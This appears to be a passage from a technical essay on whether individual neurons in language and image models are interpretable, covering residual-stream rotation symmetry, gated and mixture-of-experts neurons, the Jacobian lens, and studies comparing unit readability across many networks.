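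Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei found a cell like this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015). They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code, then coloured each character by a cell's value. Besides the quotation cell, they found one that tracked position within a line and another that tracked how deeply code was indented. Most cells had no obvious role, and Karpathy estimated in a blog post that about 5% were easy to interpret. The sentiment neuron described earlier belonged to a variant of the LSTM.

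Each LSTM cell has its own gates, so the cells are natural units to inspect. A transformer's running memory, the residual stream, has no such gates.

### Why the residual stream has no natural axes

The residual stream holds one vector for each token, and every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. For an MLP layer, leaving normalisation aside for now, the update is

h ← h + W_out f(W_in h)

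where h is the stream, W_in holds the neurons' incoming weights and W_out their outgoing weights. Suppose an engineer rotates the stream with a matrix R, so that it becomes Rh. If the engineer also replaces W_in with W_in Rᵀ and W_out with R W_out, each neuron's sum stays the same, because W_in RᵀR h = W_in h (undoing a rotation restores the original vector).

This can be checked by hand with two coordinates. Suppose the stream is (3, 1) and a ReLU neuron has weights of 2 and −1, so its activation is 6 − 1 = 5. If its output vector is (1, 0), it adds (5, 0) to the stream, which becomes (8, 1). Turning everything by 90 degrees changes any (x, y) to (−y, x). The stream becomes (−1, 3), the weights become 1 and 2, and the activation is still −1 + 6 = 5. The output vector is now (0, 1), so the stream becomes (−1, 8), which is (8, 1) turned by 90 degrees. If the engineer adjusts the attention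 weights, the initial token vectors and the final scoring matrix in the same way, the model gives the same output for every text. The question of what coordinate 17 of the stream means may therefore have no answer, since an equivalent model could have different numbers there.

An engineer who rotates the residual stream must use the same rotation at every layer, because the skip connections carry the stream from one layer to the next unchanged. The axes are therefore arbitrary for the model as a whole, but all its layers share them.

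The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* compares nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting weights. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a few learned features, failed badly when moved from one copy to another. The copies had learned matching features, but only up to an unknown rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a similar approximate match between language models and image models.

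Inside the MLP layer, by contrast, the neuron basis is fixed because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons have sums of 2 and −2, so their activations are 2 and 0. If we first mix the sums at 45 degrees, as with the dogs and lamps earlier, we get 0 and 2.83. The ReLU leaves both unchanged, and undoing the mixing gives 2 and −2 instead of 2 and 0. The function has changed, and in general no adjustment to the other weights can restore it. An engineer can reorder or rescale the neurons, but cannot mix them freely.

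There is some evidence that a fixed basis is useful, even though it isn't necessarily readable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so an explanation that uses neurons doesn't have to involve more parts than one that uses SAE features.

### Training and normalisation

The rotation argument shows that the stream's coordinates don't have to mean anything, but training may still treat them differently. In real models, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) rules out normalisation and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributes the difference to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradients,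 so its behaviour depends on the choice of axes. Which coordinates become large may still differ between copies, so this finding is compatible with the results from the nine Pythia models.

*Bag of Dims*, a study from Amazon, makes the stronger claim that neurons write along the axes of the residual stream. It describes each feature by its pattern of plus and minus signs across the stream's coordinates. Up to 20% of features matched the output vector of a single neuron, with the signs agreeing on more than 70% of coordinates. None of the random controls matched.

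The sign agreement alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. Two vectors 54 degrees apart agree in sign on about 70% of coordinates for a typical choice of axes, so a neuron and a feature that point in roughly the same direction would usually pass this test even if the axes were rotated. Repeating the measurement on a randomly rotated stream would show whether the original axes are special.

Normalisation also complicates inspection. Before each attention or MLP layer, most transformers divide the stream by its overall size and multiply each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. Older models such as GPT-2 also subtract the average of the coordinates. The division works the same after a rotation, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The gain and the subtraction depend on the axes, but both are linear, so researchers can absorb them into the next weights. *The Platonic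 Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* does this for the weights that score each token.

The division can't be absorbed into the weights, because it depends on the input. A neuron that adds 2 to a coordinate has an effect of about 2 when the typical coordinate has size 1, but only about 0.5 when other layers have raised that size to 4. Ablating a neuron also changes the size of the stream, which slightly rescales every other neuron's contribution. Adding up contributions, which was exact in the tomato example, is therefore only approximate in a transformer unless the analyst holds the size fixed.

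### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

An attention head brings information to a token by taking a weighted average of vectors it calculates from earlier tokens. To get the weights, it scores every earlier token and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Researchers call these numbers attention weights, but the model calculates them anew for every text instead of learning them, so they are closer to activations.

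Attention weights may not show which words caused a model's prediction. If a model rates a film review as negative and 80% of its attention is on "dreadful", that word may not be the reason for the rating. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. For many examples, they could also construct a very different set of attention weights that gave almost the same prediction.

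Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). On some of the datasets, a model that gave every word equal attention did about as well as one with learned attention, so learned attention contributed little there. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each example without changing the rest of the model. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce different attention weights, those weights guided a simpler classifier less well than the originals did. They argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one wrong.

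The two sides partly disagree about whether an explanation must be the only possible account of a prediction. Readers who think it must will side with Jain and Wallace, while those who want one workable account may accept attention weights after testing them. Neither paper supports using attention weights as explanations without a test.

In a transformer, a head's attention weights may not show how much each word contributes to its output. A head might put 0.9 of its attention on a token whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on a token whose vector has length 5. The first contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.5. After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from earlier positions, so a head that attends to the position of "film" may be using information from the word "dreadful" before it.

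In a transformer, a neuron's input depends on much more than the current token. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found that some heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small behave approximately like a weighted sum over the surrounding text. The MLP layers that follow can use this summary to detect properties of the whole passage. For example, one first-layer neuron distinguishes American English from Commonwealth English. A gallery that highlights only the tokens where this neuron fires might show ordinary words with nothing in common. The researchers found such neurons using the model's weights and a single sample text, without collecting activations on a large corpus.

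### Gated neurons and their two signs

The MLP layers of Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use gated neurons. Each has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and calculates two weighted sums of the same input x:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, with a minimum of about −0.28 in between. The first factor acts as a gate that is open when g·x is well above zero, so that the activation scales with u·x, and nearly closed when g·x is well below zero.

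If g·x = 2 and u·x = −1.5, then SiLU(2) is 1.76 and the activation is about −2.64. If g·x = −3 and u·x is still −1.5, then SiLU(−3) is −0.14 and the activation is about +0.21.

| g·x | u·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | +2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −3 | 1.5 | −0.21 |
| −3 | −1.5 | +0.21 |

A ReLU neuron's activation is either positive or zero, so a researcher can learn what the neuron responds to by looking at its highest activations. A gated neuron's activation can also be negative, and an activation of −2.64 affects the residual stream just as strongly as +2.64, in the opposite direction. A tool that shows only the examples with the highest activations would miss the strongly negative ones, and so miss what the neuron does in those cases. Choi and colleagues therefore wrote two descriptions for each Llama neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative.

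The sign of a neuron's activation is an arbitrary result of training. If we flip the sign of every weight in u and in the neuron's output vector, the activation changes sign but the neuron adds exactly the same thing to the stream, so the sign has meaning only together with the output vector. The sign also doesn't show which combination of sums produced the activation, since a small positive activation can come from a weakly open gate or from two negative sums. A researcher has to record g·x and u·x separately to distinguish these cases.

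Gating also makes single incoming weights harder to interpret. In a plain neuron, increasing an input with a positive weight raises the sum. In a gated neuron, the effect also depends on g·x. If an input has a weight of 1 in u and 0 in g, one more unit of it raises the activation by 1.76 when g·x is 2, but lowers it by 0.14 when g·x is −3. This is the same problem as the two switches in the linear models, but within a single neuron. But gating lets the neuron compute a combination such as "this word, but only in this context", which a plain neuron can only approximate with a threshold.

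### Neurons behind a router

In a mixture of experts, a neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's router chooses six of 384 experts for each token. If it used them all equally, each expert would receive about 1.6% of tokens, so a researcher would need 64 times as much text as for an ordinary MLP to collect the same number of examples per neuron. In practice, some experts receive fewer tokens than others.

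In a mixture-of-experts model, what a neuron appears to respond to depends on the router as well as on the neuron's own weights. For example, a neuron's weights might respond to the word "class" in both Python programs and stories about schools. If its expert receives only programming text, all of the neuron's top-activating examples will be Python, and the obvious label will be "Python class definitions". That label correctly describes the neuron's behaviour in the working model, but it is too narrow as an account of the weights and may fail if further training changes the router. Running the neuron on text that the router normally sends elsewhere would show what else its weights respond to, and would give some evidence on whether newer models only look more readable.

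In a mixture-of-experts layer, an expert's neurons have no activation for a token unless the router selects that expert. If a program records these missing activations as zeros, they can't be distinguished from the zeros of neurons that ran but did not activate. A small change to the input can also make the router select a different expert, so a neuron's contribution can appear or vanish suddenly even though its weighted sum of inputs would hardly change. The router usually multiplies each selected expert's output by a score, so an activation of 2 in an expert with a score of 0.1 adds only 0.2 times the neuron's output vector.

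Routing shortens the list of neurons an analyst has to consider for any one token, because the neurons in inactive experts can be ignored. According to inneratom-ai, the experts chosen for a token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have 4,096 neurons in total, and a shared expert that is always active adds more.

### Reading a neuron by its output vector

The changes so far mostly make it harder to tell what a neuron responds to, but what it adds to the residual stream is simpler. Each neuron has one column of outgoing weights, its output vector w, and on every token it adds its activation times w to the stream. The vector stays the same whatever made the neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is one that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour.

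The easiest way to interpret a neuron's output vector w is through the model's vocabulary. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. Multiplying W_U by w gives the amount by which the neuron would directly raise or lower each token's score, apart from normalisation. Researchers sort the tokens by this amount and look at both ends of the list, because a negative activation reverses the effect and raises the tokens at the bottom. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that earlier work had found that many output vectors promote interpretable concepts when projected this way. The blog post *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* began from the observation that a single neuron's output can often account for the token a model generates.

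The projection needs no text. Davies (2025), in *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer*, mapped all of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons in under 15 minutes and found neurons for "dog" and "California". Davies projected the incoming weights u rather than the output vectors, so the results show which direction in the stream a neuron responds to, and a neuron may respond to one concept and add another. More than 75% of neurons had the same top token before and after the model was trained to be an assistant.

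Projecting directly to the vocabulary works best near the end of the network. An early layer may store a concept in a direction that later layers convert before the model produces a word. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and W_U takes the score for "been" from the first and the score for "legs" from the second. An early neuron adds (1, 0), so the projection gives "been". But if later layers usually respond by subtracting 0.8 from the first coordinate and adding 0.9 to the second, the result is (0.2, 0.9), and the neuron mainly promotes "legs".

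### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes account of these later layers. Wes Gurnee, who also led the study of Pythia neurons described earlier, introduced it with colleagues at Anthropic (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, it records how much each coordinate of the final stream changes when someone slightly changes each coordinate at an earlier layer. The researchers calculated these slopes by backpropagation on 1,000 prompts, for the current token and all later ones, and averaged them into one matrix J for each layer. The token scores for an output vector w are then

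W_U J w

In the two-coordinate example, J turns (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), so the J-lens gives "legs". The slopes are averaged across prompts because those from a single prompt would mix a vector's usual effect with its effect in that context.

The J-lens also works on the whole residual stream, where it can detect a concept in earlier layers than direct projection does. *J-Space* (2026) compares the two methods on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With direct projection, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, after which "legs" and "claws" rank higher. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a similar question, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the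 direction was part of the calculation.

The lens's word lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38–92% of the model's depth, which would be roughly layers 12 to 29 in a 32-layer model. Some of the noise comes from the averaging, because a few positions in the text have very erratic slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. This version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

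A better average doesn't help with concepts that have no word. The basic lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it handles a concept badly if its name takes several tokens. Some neurons have functions unrelated to words. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* (2024) describes one that fires if the previous token contains a comma, and others that depend on position in the text. These neurons may help other parts of the network keep track of structure, and a list of the words they promote could be meaningless or, worse, look meaningful by chance.

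Averaging can also hide an effect completely. If a neuron's output raises the score for "bank" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average slope is 0. The connection-weight method failed on 2|x| for the same reason.

The slopes also describe small changes, while a strong activation is a large one. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered a model towards one task but, added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. These results show that a direction need not have one meaning at every strength, and that correct labels for two vectors may not be enough to predict their combined effect. They don't show that ordinary neurons behave this way, because Hewitt trained the vectors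 to have these effects.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, an outside researcher expects the J-lens to be a useful but limited tool, for example for generating hypotheses about why a model behaved strangely. For a single neuron, the hypothesis would be that it promotes the words the J-lens lists for it, which an experiment can then test.

### Three objections to studying neurons

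Most researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used output vectors and the J-lens to revisit these objections. They tested their answers by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

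On the first objection, they accept that one neuron can have unrelated triggers, but they found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once (in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled). The "John" neuron, number 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also shows why the sign matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. Someone who projected w and looked only at the top of the list would miss the name.

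The same neuron shows a weakness of measuring concepts by words. Its two triggers, a password cracker and the author of a Gospel, share only a name, but this method counts them as one concept. It would do the same for a neuron that promoted "bank" for both rivers and loans, even if later layers had to work out which meaning applied. The 1% also covers only what the lens can express in words. If a neuron adds the word "John" and a signal about sentence structure that matches no word, the lens will show only "John".

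A low rate can still mean many cases. If 1,000 neurons contribute noticeably to a token, 1% of them is ten. An analyst can check ten neurons individually, and ten is far fewer than if nearly every neuron added an arbitrary mixture.

On the second objection, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer used its own coordinates, an output vector they moved to a different layer would mean something else there, or nothing. The shared axes of the residual stream make stability possible but don't guarantee it, because any layer can subtract a vector and add a different one in its place. Earlier evidence had suggested that this happens often. The tuned lens, for example, uses a separately trained translation for each layer to predict the model's final output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, only the last layers have to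 align with the vocabulary.

The two findings can both be true because each layer can change the whole stream a great deal by adding new material, while a vector already there keeps its meaning. In the spider example, the top word changed from "spiders" to "legs" as the model moved on to the next step, but the direction for "spider" need not have changed. Stable meanings let someone studying a circuit compare neurons in different layers directly. If a neuron in layer 10 and one in layer 20 have similar output vectors, they probably do similar things. The result holds only roughly and for most layers, so comparisons between distant layers still need checking.

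The third objection turned out to be correct as an observation. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it through several paths that a person could follow. If the question is which city the Eiffel Tower is in, for example, some neurons might promote "Paris" directly, others "France", and others "tower" or "French". Switching off any one of them would leave the rest, so the model would still give the answer, as it did when we removed the tomato neuron.

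This kind of spreading differs from the kind that superposition implies, in which the neurons that store a fact could each have labels unrelated to it. The size of the difference depends on how strictly one judges "related", since nearly any neuron for geography, buildings or Europe could count as related to the Eiffel Tower. One control would be to mix the neurons for one fact with those for another and measure how often judges could sort them correctly without being told which is which.

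## Whether better or larger models have less readable units

The architectural changes described so far could make neurons harder or easier to read, so their overall effect has to be measured by giving many networks the same test. Researchers have done this on a large scale for image networks, and less directly for language models.

### Testing people on nine image networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could predict the behaviour of units in nine image networks. Much as in Borowski and colleagues' study, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

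The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 with 89 million. Some pairs differed in only one respect. For example, one ResNet-50 was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and another on 400 million captioned images. A third was trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead a network. The researchers tested 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. About 76,000 of these responses passed all the quality checks.

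With photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, so a large gain in accuracy came with little change in readability. No newer network did better than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers did worse. With synthetic images as examples, participants' scores fell as the networks' accuracy rose. But researchers had developed the methods for making such images mainly on GoogLeNet, which may have given it an advantage even though Zimmermann's team adjusted the most important settings for each network.

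The figure of 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. In a harder version, the more activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so about 12,000 photographs activated the unit even more. In tests of this version on two variants of ResNet-50, participants' accuracy fell steeply when the examples were photographs, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Accuracy at the 99th percentile was close to chance when the examples were synthetic images.

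One possible explanation is that the unit responds to something different at its strongest activations, so the examples and the new photographs show different things. The activations did not form a separate cluster at the top, which is evidence against a sharp break, but the change could still be gradual, like that of the Titanic neuron described earlier. Units that were easy at the extremes also did not reliably stay easy in the harder versions, so a ranking of networks based on extreme images may be a poor guide to how readable their units are in ordinary use.

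### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would have cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that does the same task using DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

For each of the two new photographs, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If d₁ is the result for the photograph that really activates the unit more, and d₂ the result for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

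p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(d₁ − d₂)))

Logistic regression uses this formula to turn a sum into a probability. The constant k sets how confident the program is, and the researchers fitted it to human answers for 5% of the units in the earlier study.

Suppose the first photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.40 to the weak ones, so d₁ is 0.20. The second has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so d₂ is −0.10. If k is 6, the exponent is −1.8 and p is 0.86. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs. A score near 0.5 means the examples don't help in choosing, and a score near 1 means the choice is easy.

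The scores closely matched the human results, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. The researchers estimated that 0.82 was the maximum possible for single units, given the noise in people's answers. They also used the score to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and tested these on 236 new participants. People did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest.

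### What 835 networks showed

The automated score made it possible to test more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The correlation between a network's average score and its accuracy on ImageNet was about −0.5, so more accurate networks tended to have less readable units.

A correlation of −0.5 means that accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the scores. The 835 networks also include many variants of the same few designs, so they are not 835 independent pieces of evidence. The networks with the best combinations of accuracy and readability show how much the two can diverge:

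| Network | ImageNet accuracy (first guess correct) | Average unit score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The ResNet-50 in the table is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its score is only 0.007 lower, so a network can be much better than GoogLeNet at classifying photographs while its units remain almost as readable by this measure. The most accurate networks, however, score clearly lower.

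Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network. The networks whose scores varied most also had a separate group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5, for which the examples were almost useless. A lower average may therefore mean that a network has more unreadable units, but it could still have plenty of clear ones.

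The later study also found that wider layers tended to have higher scores. The superposition hypothesis predicts this, since fewer unrelated features have to share a unit when a layer has more units. Zimmermann and colleagues took this as a hint that widening layers, instead of adding more of them, could make a network more readable. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between relative width and score was 0.94 when they sorted layers into five groups by relative width, but only 0.26 across individual layers. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation, so 0.94 greatly overstates how much width matters for any particular layer. Wide layers also tend to be in particular parts of a network, which could account for some of the difference in scores.

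To see how readability changes during training, they trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch and then declined, while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to understand. For example, an early detector for blue could help it recognise fish, which often appear against water. Even before training, the score was above chance, and many units with random weights responded mainly to colour.

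A high score can therefore mean that a unit does something simple. If a colour detector becomes a detector for a particular kind of beak, its score might fall even though the new unit is more useful for explaining how the network recognises birds.

### Studies that rank networks differently

Network Dissection, which scores units by how well they overlap with labelled image regions, gave nearly the opposite ranking. Bau and colleagues found the largest number of distinct concept detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In their comparison, the deeper networks generally had more readable units.

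Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts detected in a single late layer, a measure that favoured wide layers. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units, compared with 256 in AlexNet, so ResNet had many more chances to match a concept. They also tested the effect of width by widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and removing its large fully connected layers. The number of distinct detectors rose while accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units brought little further gain.

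They also found that in an AlexNet trained on scenes, detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the data. In the ResNet-50 study, the average score was already starting to decline at that point. The two studies measured different things. An early colour detector is easy to predict from examples but doesn't count as an object detector, while a late unit for lamps counts as one even if some of the images that activate it are confusing.

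Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measured readability in a third way. Their program uses a model such as CLIP to convert each of the images that most activate a unit into a vector, so that images with similar meanings get similar vectors. A unit is clear if its vectors are close together, and polysemantic if they form separate groups. Two units are redundant if their images mean nearly the same thing. In tests with more than 200 participants, these measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

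The paper compared the layer just before the output in several networks and found lower readability in vision transformers and in smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. Within the ResNet family, the larger ResNet-101 had clearer units than the narrow ResNet-18, which had more polysemantic ones, but ResNet-101 also had more redundant units. The paper attributes the vision transformers' low clarity partly to their lack of ReLU units, which make it easier to connect a high activation with one pattern.

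A longer, improved training recipe also gave the same architecture clearer units in this layer. The older ResNet-50 had a unit for mop-like textures that helped it recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a long corded coat. The better-trained version had a unit specifically for the dog. The older unit picked up a real visual similarity between mops and Komondors, but a measure that scores units by how selectively they respond to one class will rate the newer unit higher.

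Such class-specific units are most useful to a classifier in the layer just before the output. Findings from that layer may not apply to the middle layers, which do much of the combining of edges and textures into objects. This is one reason the ResNet-101 can look better in this study without contradicting the overall trend in the 835 networks.

### GoogLeNet's first place and its unreadable last layer

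GoogLeNet ranked first on the automated score, which seems to contradict Cammarata, who found the last layer of the same network (also called InceptionV1) almost unreadable until he retrained it with architectural improvements. If the score is right, people should have found the original easier to study than other networks.

The averages cover nearly all the layers, while the complaint was about only the last one before the output. In GoogLeNet, that layer has 1,024 units, about a seventh of the network's hidden units, so the network could rank first even if that layer scored poorly. In a hypothetical case where those units averaged 0.70 and all the others 0.94, the network's average would still be 0.91. Across the 835 networks, scores typically rose through the middle and later layers, then dropped in the last tenth.

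The high readability scores in the middle of GoogLeNet look genuine. Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on one middle layer, whose units averaged 0.91, and the learned features were not clearly more readable than the units. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged only 0.85, an autoencoder with ten times as many features as the layer had units raised the average to as much as 0.92. GoogLeNet's readable features may already have lined up with individual units, while some of those in the ResNet layer may have lain in directions that matched no single unit.

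A polysemantic unit can also score well on the automated task. Suppose a unit's strongest examples are five cats and four cars, and its weakest are empty landscapes. A new photograph of a cat resembles the first group much more than the second, because most of the first group are cats. The program can therefore pick the right photograph without explaining why the unit responds to both cats and cars. The unit would still puzzle a researcher who wants to know what it contributes to the network, so a high-scoring unit can be unreadable in Cammarata's sense.

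The choice of extreme photographs probably doesn't fully explain GoogLeNet's lead. When the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations, scores were much lower, but GoogLeNet still ranked first among the nine networks that people had tested. GoogLeNet is less accurate than most of the other networks, and its units may respond to simpler patterns. That could explain more of its lead, because simpler patterns are easier to match by appearance at any percentile. Comparing only units that detect equally complex things would show whether GoogLeNet still has an advantage.

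Scoring the original InceptionV1 and the retrained version layer by layer would test this directly. The test would need little compute, since scoring every unit in one of these networks took less than an hour on average on a single graphics processor. If the retrained network is both more accurate and more readable, it would be a clear exception to the overall correlation and would suggest that much of the trend comes from particular design choices rather than from accuracy.

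### Scores for language models of different sizes

For language models, the most direct comparison comes from a project that used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons. According to OpenAI's summary, the method worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. According to the Bau Lab's course notes, scores dropped steeply in larger models and were also lower for neurons in deeper layers.

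This result fits the idea that larger models have less readable neurons, but it depends on the tools. The describer saw excerpts of only 64 tokens. If a larger model has more neurons that track the topic of a long document or the style of its author, their activations will be hard to explain from such short excerpts. Better tools have since produced much higher scores on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, although Huang and colleagues showed that even explanations with high scores can contain errors. A fairer comparison would apply the same current tools to models of several sizes from one family.

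A layer whose neurons score low may still contain directions that a short description could capture. In layer 10 of the model the researchers studied, neurons scored 0.147 on average. The researchers then started from random directions in the layer, had GPT-4 describe each one, and adjusted the direction to fit its description better. After several rounds, the average score was 0.718. Much of this gain may be real, but the procedure directly optimised the score, so it would also have favoured any direction that happened to suit the simulator. Ordinary neurons don't have this advantage, because training never rewards them for being easy to describe.

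If Cammarata is right that neurons stay about as readable in much larger models, the drop OpenAI saw was mostly due to its tools or to the models of the time. But his audits and OpenAI's scores use different methods, so their results aren't directly comparable.

### How many neurons a token needs

We can also compare language models by counting the neurons that matter for each token. If a model needs only a few, a person has fewer to examine, whatever those neurons do. In the sparsity test by Tigges and colleagues, described earlier, keeping only the strongest 320 of the chosen experts' 4,096 activations in each layer raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's loss by 2.9%.

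They also found that the stronger an activation was, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely they could describe it. However, the 2.9% rise in loss is about what one would expect from making the model roughly 30% smaller, based on a 2020 estimate by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI that a language model's loss falls by about 5% each time its size doubles. The weak activations may therefore be unimportant for most tokens but still account for a noticeable part of a larger model's advantage.

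In November 2026, inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, in which every token uses all the neurons, and six were mixtures of experts. The group fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the share of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model needed.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose in the other families too:

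| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The families cover different size ranges, which explains part of the difference in the last column. Gemma's largest model has 100 times as many parameters as its smallest, while Granite's has four times as many. Two Granite mixture-of-experts models also showed an increase, mostly because the larger one has more layers.

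Both trends are real, and which one matters depends on the task. The falling share is encouraging for someone who wants to know whether a typical neuron is selective. It also fits the Pythia study, in which Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, although individual features varied. But explaining everything that affects a model's prediction for one token requires considering more neurons in a larger model. At ten seconds per neuron, going through them all for one token would take about a day and a half for the smallest Gemma 3 and 33 days for the largest.

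Part of the increase may come from how the group set the limit. Larger models have lower losses, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount for them. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one has a loss of 2.0, the limit allows the small model's loss to rise by 0.087 and the large one's by only 0.058. The larger model has to keep more neurons to meet this stricter limit. Repeating the test with the same absolute rise for every model would show how much this matters.

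Neither count measures whether anyone can understand the neurons that remain. A model could make each prediction with a few hundred neurons that all respond to strange mixtures, or with 100,000 that each have an obvious function. Zimmermann and colleagues examined a related measure in their study of people's answers and found that image units that fired on few images were not noticeably easier to understand than others.

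### Whether routing makes neurons look cleaner

Some evidence suggests that mixtures of experts have more readable neurons than dense models. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) compared the two using probes limited to a few neurons, as the Pythia study had. They found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic, and that the difference grew when the router sent each token to a smaller share of the experts. Most of the largest new models are mixtures of experts, so a change made for efficiency may also have made their neurons more readable.

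The check by inneratom-ai complicates this conclusion. The team called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. The team then replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective with the k-means groups as with the router's.

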